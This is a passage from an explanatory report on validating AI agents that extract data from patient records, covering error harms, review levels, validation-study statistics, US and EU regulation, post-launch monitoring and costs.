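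| Double the correct dose of an anticoagulant (blood thinner) | The doctor who continues the drug in hospital and the nurse who gives it | A pharmacist's review, or a blood test for some of these drugs | Staff can correct the dose, but a bleed in the brain may cause permanent damage |
| Stage II recorded for a stage III tumour | The oncologist and surgeon who plan treatment | A meeting where specialists look at the scans and pathology again | They can change the plan before treatment, but may not be able to make up for a delay |

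The allergy leaves the least room for error. Prescribing software checks each new drug against the patient's allergy list, so if the agent fills in that list and misses the allergy, no warning will appear. A wrong stage could affect the whole course of treatment, but several people normally look at the original evidence first, which protects against the error unless they rely on the agent's summary instead.

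Public reports of harm mostly concern AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations and are not extraction agents. According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that scribes had recorded wrong drugs and diagnoses. *英國NHS警告：AI醫療記錄系統出錯* (星島日報, 2026) reports that one scribe turned "no demyelination" into serious nerve damage, which alarmed the patient. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found an invented claim of drug use in a medical letter. An extraction agent could later copy such a mistake accurately into a registry.

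There seems to be no public account of a patient physically injured by an extraction agent's error. That may be because few hospitals use these agents for care, or because nobody traces injuries back to the agents' errors. ECRI, a US patient safety organization, opened its incident-reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

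So far, the evidence on harm comes from simulations and expert ratings. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out relevant information. Errors by GPT-4 and an older model had an average potential-harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. The Munich figure of 7% for clinically significant errors also came from an expert's rating.

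### Which uses need which review

The table lists uses roughly from most to least tolerant of error. In sampled review, people check a random sample and either correct the estimates or review more values if they find too many errors. The level of review in each row is a judgment, and the last column gives its basis.

| Use | Error that matters most | Defensible review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of trial candidates | Missed patients | Unattended extraction, if staff confirm eligibility before enrolment | Arithmetic for the false alarms; reasoning for the review |
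| Counting how common a condition is | False alarms when the condition is rare | Sampled review, with a corrected count | Mathematics |
| Registry statistics | The same mistake in every hospital | Sampled review for each field; full review of weak dates and treatment tables | Data on field accuracy from Essen; reasoning about the effect on statistics |
| Survival studies | Missed deaths and progressions | Sampled review in large studies; full review of these events in small ones | Mathematics and the replications, which disagree |
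| Comparing treatments | Errors that differ between the groups | Sampled review within each treatment group, with corrected results | Mathematics and data from Xie and colleagues, though possibly not from a language model |
| Hospital quality reports | A complication wrongly reported or missed | Full review of complication fields | Reasoning |
| Background summary for a clinician | A missing diagnosis or drug | Full review, including a search for omissions | Data on error rates from Munich; reasoning about harm |
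| Allergies, drug doses and tumour stage used for treatment | Any error that changes treatment | Full review against the original record before anyone acts | Reasoning; no measured rate of patient harm |

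## What must a validation study show before the agent is used, and what must be checked afterwards?

A validation study must show that an agent's errors are acceptable for its intended use, tested on patients whose records the team has not used to improve it. Staff must keep checking the agent after launch because models, records and hospital software change.

### Setting limits and freezing the system

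Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down what the data is for, what an error in each field would do, and how many errors are acceptable. Otherwise, the team could easily decide afterwards that 84% was good enough for dates. This example plan is for an invented comparison of two lymphoma drugs, and its limits are illustrative.

| Field | What an error would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
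| Date of first progression | Lengthen or shorten the apparent disease control | Within 30 days for at least 90% of patients, with similar error rates for both drugs |
| Date of death or last follow-up | Make a drug look safer if the agent misses deaths | At most 2% of deaths missed |
| Lines of treatment | Put patients in the wrong group | At most 3% of patients in the wrong group |
| Smoking history | Slightly weaken a statistical adjustment | At least 85% correct |

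A validation study has no standard limits to adopt. D'Ambrosio, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Data Curation Best Practices and Innovations for Real-World Evidence*, point out that existing frameworks share no common threshold even for how much missing data is acceptable. Drug companies partly funded their white paper, which comes from a health policy institute at Duke University.

The team then freezes the system, including the model version, settings, prompts, field definitions, tools and search index, because a score applies only to the version that produced it. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) froze their pipeline before the final check in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. It turned 300,720 US hospital discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for simple sections and Gemini models for complex ones. The pipeline is not an agent, but much of their validation method would work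 for one.

### Unseen patients and blind abstractors

The test patients must be different from those the team used to write and adjust the prompts. Splitting the data by document is not enough, because a letter in the test set may be a near copy of one the team has already read.

The sample should include extra patients with very long records, since the Munich study had only ten patients in its longest group. Suppose a team draws 100 patients from the longest tenth of records and 200 from the rest, and the agent scores 75% on the long records and 85% on the others. The simple average over the 300 patients is 81.7%, which is too low for the whole hospital because long records make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the hospital's records. Weighting each score by its group's share of the hospital's records gives 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 85% = 84%.

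Two abstractors then extract every field from the full record without seeing the agent's output, and a third person settles their disagreements. If the team later rechecks the answers where the agent and the reference differ, it should also recheck a random sample of matches.

Schwethelm and colleagues used a quicker method, in which three doctors compared each extraction with its source text. This measures whether doctors accept an extraction when they see it, not whether they would have reached the same answer independently. The method suited their task because the source was one section of one document, but it would be too weak a test for an agent that searches a whole record.

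The doctors read 50 of the 171 cases for each section twice, and the researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa, but for a yes-or-no judgment it sets chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* at 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of "yes" answers. This keeps the score from falling sharply when nearly all answers are the same. If two doctors each mark 97% of values as correct and agree on 95% of them, kappa is 0.14 and AC1 is 0.95.

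However, AC1 can be high even when reviewers mostly disagree about which values are wrong. In this example, at least one doctor rejected 5.5% of the values, but both rejected only 0.5%. A validation report should give both percentages alongside AC1.

### Scoring and stress tests

A validation study should report wrong, missing and invented values separately for each field, because a single accuracy figure does not show how common each kind of error is. The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* recorded 454 errors in 13,744 judgments. About half (231) were omissions, 157 were wrong details such as a dose or category, 42 changed the clinical meaning, 14 were inventions, and 10 marked the wrong lines of text.

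The plan also needs a rule for scoring unclear cases, set before the results are known, because the rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. The doctors labelled 992 judgments ambiguous, and the researchers excluded these when they calculated accuracy. For medications at discharge, accuracy was 97.2%, but it would have been about 74% if every ambiguous value had counted as wrong. Excluding them was reasonable, because one doctor had routinely used the label when the note gave no drug strength.

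Accuracy per entry can be much higher than accuracy per case. In the past medical history section, 95.2% of entries were right, but only 72.8% of cases had every entry right. Accuracy per entry matters more for counting a condition across a hospital, while accuracy per case matters more for showing one patient's history to a doctor.

Clinicians should grade the severity of each error without knowing whether it came from the agent or a human abstractor. Mixing the two sets of errors makes this possible and also gives a human rate for comparison.

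The team should also run the agent several times on different days and report pass^k. It should then test the agent on a copy of the record system with deliberate faults, such as an outage or a misfiled letter. If staff will review the output once the agent is in use, they should also review it for some of the test patients, because the reviewed values are what reach the database.

The last test runs the same frozen version of the agent at a second hospital. If the agent does badly there and the team rewrites its prompts, the team needs to test the revised version on new patients from that hospital.

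### How many patients?

To estimate an accuracy *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, a study needs about *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² independent cases. Schwethelm and colleagues expected an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, which gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0036 = 171 cases per section. Halving the margin to 3 points would require 683 cases.

The assumed accuracy of 80% was cautious for single values but too high for whole cases. Past medical histories were entirely correct in 72.8% of cases, so the margin of error was 6.4 points instead of 6. A team that cannot estimate accuracy in advance can use *p* = 0.5, which requires the most cases (267 for a 6-point margin).

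Serious errors need a different calculation, because the aim is to show that they are rare. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So if a study finds none in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Each serious error found increases the number of cases needed to support the same claim.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
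|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 474 |
| 2 | about 630 |

The team has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it plans for 300 but adds 174 more after finding one serious error, and passes the agent if those contain none, an agent with a true serious-error rate of 1% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. A small study is also likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one serious error in 300 cases.

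Validation for rare conditions requires reviewing even more charts. A random sample would need about 4,000 patients to include 200 with a condition that affects 5%. Reviewing a larger share of the patients the agent flagged requires fewer chart reviews, but it undercounts errors among the other patients unless the team weights the results. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes such a method, in which the team reviews a random sample of charts with known selection probabilities. This invented example has 20,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the condition.

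| | Patients | Charts reviewed | Condition found | Patients each chart represents | Estimated total with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,100 | 220 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 18,900 | 378 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

Without the weights, the agent appears to find 180 of 182 cases (99%). With them, the estimate is 900 of 1,000 (90%). The team has read 598 charts instead of 4,000, but its estimate of missed cases depends on only two patients, so the true recall could plausibly be between about 71% and 99%. Reviewing 1,890 unflagged charts and finding ten cases would narrow that range to about 83% to 95%. Oversampling therefore saves much more work when measuring precision than when measuring recall.

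### Many values from few patients

The 7,326 values in the Essen study came from only 99 patients. Errors for the same patient can share a cause, such as an unreadable scan, so 74 values from one patient usually carry less information than 74 values from different patients. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of values by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of values per patient and *ρ* measures how strongly errors cluster within patients.

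With an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 73 × 0.05 = 4.65, so the 7,326 values provide as much information as about 1,575 independent ones. The margin of error around 96.5% grows from ±0.4 to ±0.9 points. Adding fields to the form helps little, because at this *ρ* 99 patients provide at most as much information as 99 / 0.05 = 1,980 independent values, however many fields the form has.

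Each field has only 99 values. The physicians accepted 55 of the 99 dates of death or last follow-up, so the margin of error for that field is about ±10 percentage points. A team that cares most about one date should therefore recruit more patients rather than add more fields.

Patients can also contribute very different numbers of values. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025), a study of conventionally extracted record data, reviewers checked between 13 and 763 data points per patient in the first rounds. In a pooled average, one patient with 763 values would count as much as about 59 patients with 13 each.

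Resampling whole patients handles both problems without any assumption about *ρ*. Schwethelm and colleagues drew 171 cases at random from their 171, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

### The VALID framework

VALID, the framework behind Flatiron's comparisons, is one of the few published plans for validating model-extracted patient data. Estevez and colleagues at Flatiron, a data company, published it in a cancer informatics journal in March 2026.

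The first part measures accuracy for each variable. According to Medical Economics (2025), Flatiron compares the model with a primary and a duplicate human abstractor. Ward and colleagues used test sets of 349 to 500 patients from US prostate cancer records. The model's F1 was 2.1% lower than the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and its date, and 0.5% lower for whether the cancer had become resistant to hormone treatment.

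Lhoste and colleagues found gaps in F1 score of up to 2.6 points for diagnosis dates in 587 UK patients, counting dates within 30 days as correct. A 30-day error matters little when median survival is over three years, but it could matter a lot for a cancer that progresses within three months. Neither team's conference abstract gives confidence intervals for these gaps or the F1 scores, which are needed because a model can be close to human performance on a variable that people also extract badly.

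The second part is to check the finished dataset for implausible patterns. Surgeons rarely remove the prostate if the cancer has already spread at diagnosis, so Lhoste and colleagues checked how often the dataset recorded this operation for such patients. It was recorded for 0.3% of them, compared with 15.2% of patients whose cancer spread later.

The third part repeats known analyses, because data can be accurate on each variable and still give the wrong answer to a research question. Writing for Flatiron, Cohen (2025) explains in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that a date wrong by a few days can put events in the wrong order. Accuracy may also vary between drugs or groups of patients.

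Estevez and colleagues therefore also recommend breaking the scores down by demographic group. Each group then needs a large enough sample, because with 40 patients and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points.

VALID evaluates datasets, so a hospital with a live agent would need to add tests for repeated runs and tool failures.

### A pipeline that completed every report

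An agent can complete an extraction and still get it wrong. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Odisho, 2026) describes a system at the University of California, San Francisco that sends prostate MRI reports to GPT-4, one prompt at a time, and stores 16 data elements from each report. It processed all 1,800 reports in the test, taking 8.9 seconds and costing $0.009 per report.

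The 100% completion rate shows that the software ran and returned output in the right format. By design, the study did not measure accuracy again, and relied on the group's two earlier studies. Median accuracy across fields was 98.1% in one, with 424 prostate MRI reports, and agreement with manual extraction was above 95% in the other, with 228.

That is good evidence for the same prompts on the same kind of report. But the system also lets researchers edit the prompts, switch models and choose other types of document, and the earlier scores do not cover those changes. Odisho accepts that people still need to check critical values. The database already stores prompts under version control, so UCSF could block any prompt version that lacks its own validation result.

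### What US regulators recommend

The rules depend on where the data goes. For drug companies, the main US document is *Real-World Data*, final but non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in July 2024. It covers studies that use patient records or insurance claims to support a decision about a drug.

A company that uses AI to extract data from notes should describe in its study protocol the algorithm's assumptions and settings, the data used to build it, how experts helped develop it, and the validation results. The FDA considers checking a key variable for every patient the most rigorous approach. If that is not feasible, it recommends checking the variable in a sufficiently large, representative sample of the study's patients. An earlier validation should ideally have used the same data source and similar patients. The agency also recommends estimating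 how extraction errors could change the study's result.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is more specific about AI, but the official FDA listing still labels it a draft. It sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan the tests.
5. Carry them out.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
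7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

Risk combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the agency's examples, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials of medicine are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium. By the same logic, an agent that is the only source of progression dates in a drug study needs stricter tests than one whose dates staff check against the scans.

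The draft also recommends using independent test data, giving a confidence interval for every performance estimate and, if a person is part of the process, testing the person and the AI together. It suggests repeatability studies as one way to measure uncertainty.

These recommendations may change. FDA officials have noted more submissions that use both AI and data from routine care, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from a society for regulatory professionals. But in July, Bilodeau reported that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026). US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order (FDA website, 2026), so searches for updates need to include that term too.

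### Medical devices, Europe and reporting

The FDA's draft does not cover whether an AI model is a medical device, which depends on its intended use. An agent that fills in a research table is probably less likely to count as one than an agent that lists a patient's drugs for a prescriber. According to *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose output clinicians can independently review. A record agent may not meet that condition in practice, because a clinician who sees only the cited passages cannot review the documents the agent missed.

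The rules for tools that hospitals build themselves are also under debate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is seeking comments on a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI.

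The requirements of European law also depend on how the agent is used. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs approval from an outside body, and the EU AI Act then treats it as high-risk. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a hospital should check which dates now apply.

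In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency and the FDA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). In the UK, NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, has added AI extraction from free text to its framework for real-world evidence. D'Ambrosio and colleagues note that it covers training data, model performance and comparison with human abstractors, and refers to VALID.

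Researchers can use TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, when they publish medical research on language models. It helps readers see what a study did, but researchers can complete every item for an agent that is not accurate enough to use.

### Checks after launch

The basic check is to draw a small random sample of patients each month and have an abstractor extract their data without seeing the agent's values. If the agent got a field wrong for 4% of patients in validation, and the hospital checks that field for 50 patients a month, the hospital would expect about two errors and could investigate if it finds six or more.

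If nothing has changed, this alarm goes off in 1.4% of months. If the error rate has tripled to 12%, the alarm has a 56% chance of going off in the first month and a 92% chance of going off within three months. But a form with 74 such fields is likely to produce about one false alarm a month. A sensible compromise is to monitor only the most important fields this way and to confirm each alarm with a second sample.

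Some monitoring takes almost no staff time. The hospital can track how often each field is blank, how often fixed rules reject a value, and how often an extracted value differs from a coded one. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the sex stated in discharge summaries matched the coded entry for 99.96% of patients whose sex was documented. A sudden fall in such agreement would suggest a fault, but steady agreement would not show that harder fields are still accurate.

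The team should decide in advance which changes require new tests. The FDA has a formal version of this for AI medical devices, and Yoo (2025) describes its final guidance on planned changes from August 2025. For a record agent, a plan could look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Every field, with repeated runs |
| Prompt or field definition | Every field that shares the prompt |
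| Search tool or index | Blank fields, dates, treatment tables and the longest records |
| Record system or document template | Tool faults, and new patients whose records use the new format |
| New department or hospital | A new sample from that site |

Changing one instruction can affect fields that seem unrelated. Schwethelm and colleagues found that each rule they added to a prompt made the model more likely to apply exceptions to simple cases.

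Retesting takes less work if the team runs the old and new versions on the same stored records. With 300 patients and 74 fields, there are 22,200 values. If the versions differ on 4% of them, people need to check only 888 to learn which version is more accurate. Some values would differ even without a change, so the team should first run the old version twice to see how many. This comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make. The stored records also become less useful as a test if the team keeps adjusting prompts to fit them, so it should regularly add new patients.

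The hospital should set rules for who can switch the agent off and when. One value from the wrong patient's record is reason enough to stop the whole system until someone finds the cause. If a single field exceeds its error limit, staff can review every value for that field while the agent continues to extract the others. The hospital also has to find the values already affected, which is possible only if the database records the agent version and extraction date for each value. Staff can then recheck everything extracted since the last sample that passed review.

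### Does validation cost more than it saves?

Running a model over the records can be cheap. Schwethelm and colleagues spent €1,894.61 to extract data from 300,720 discharge summaries, less than one cent each. Validation can cost far more than the extraction because it needs skilled people.

The earlier comparison of review methods assumed that a person needs 2 minutes to find a value and 15 seconds to check one against its cited passage. By this rough estimate, the agent saves about 130 minutes per patient on a 74-field form. A validation study in which two abstractors each extract all 74 fields for 300 patients takes 1,480 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. The hospital recovers those hours after using the agent on about 690 patients. If it then checks every field for 50 patients a month, monitoring uses up the time saved on another 57 patients each month.

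The objection is therefore correct for a study of 100 patients. Staff should extract the data by hand, or use the agent and check every value against the full record. Neuse and colleagues also considered human verification essential in their bowel disease study.

Larger projects can reduce the work of validation in several ways. The 300 test patients' data must be extracted anyway, so only the second reading and the settling of disagreements are extra work. The team can fully validate only the fields where an error would matter, and can have two people read only some of the charts. Schwethelm and colleagues read 50 of 171 cases twice, so they needed 221 readings per section instead of 342. Monitoring ten important fields instead of 74 takes about 17 hours a month instead of 123.

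Reviewing in stages can also expose a fault before the team has spent its whole budget. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, reviewing the first 52 patients showed that the extraction software wrongly expected vital signs at every visit. The researchers chose later patients to provide the most useful information, and stopped at 100 of 1,000. In the journal version, they acknowledge that validating even a subset takes a lot of time and money.

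The estimated savings also assume that the values the agent extracts are good enough to use. If a hospital skips validation and later finds that a date field was wrong for a third of its patients, it has to extract that field again and repeat any study that relied on it.
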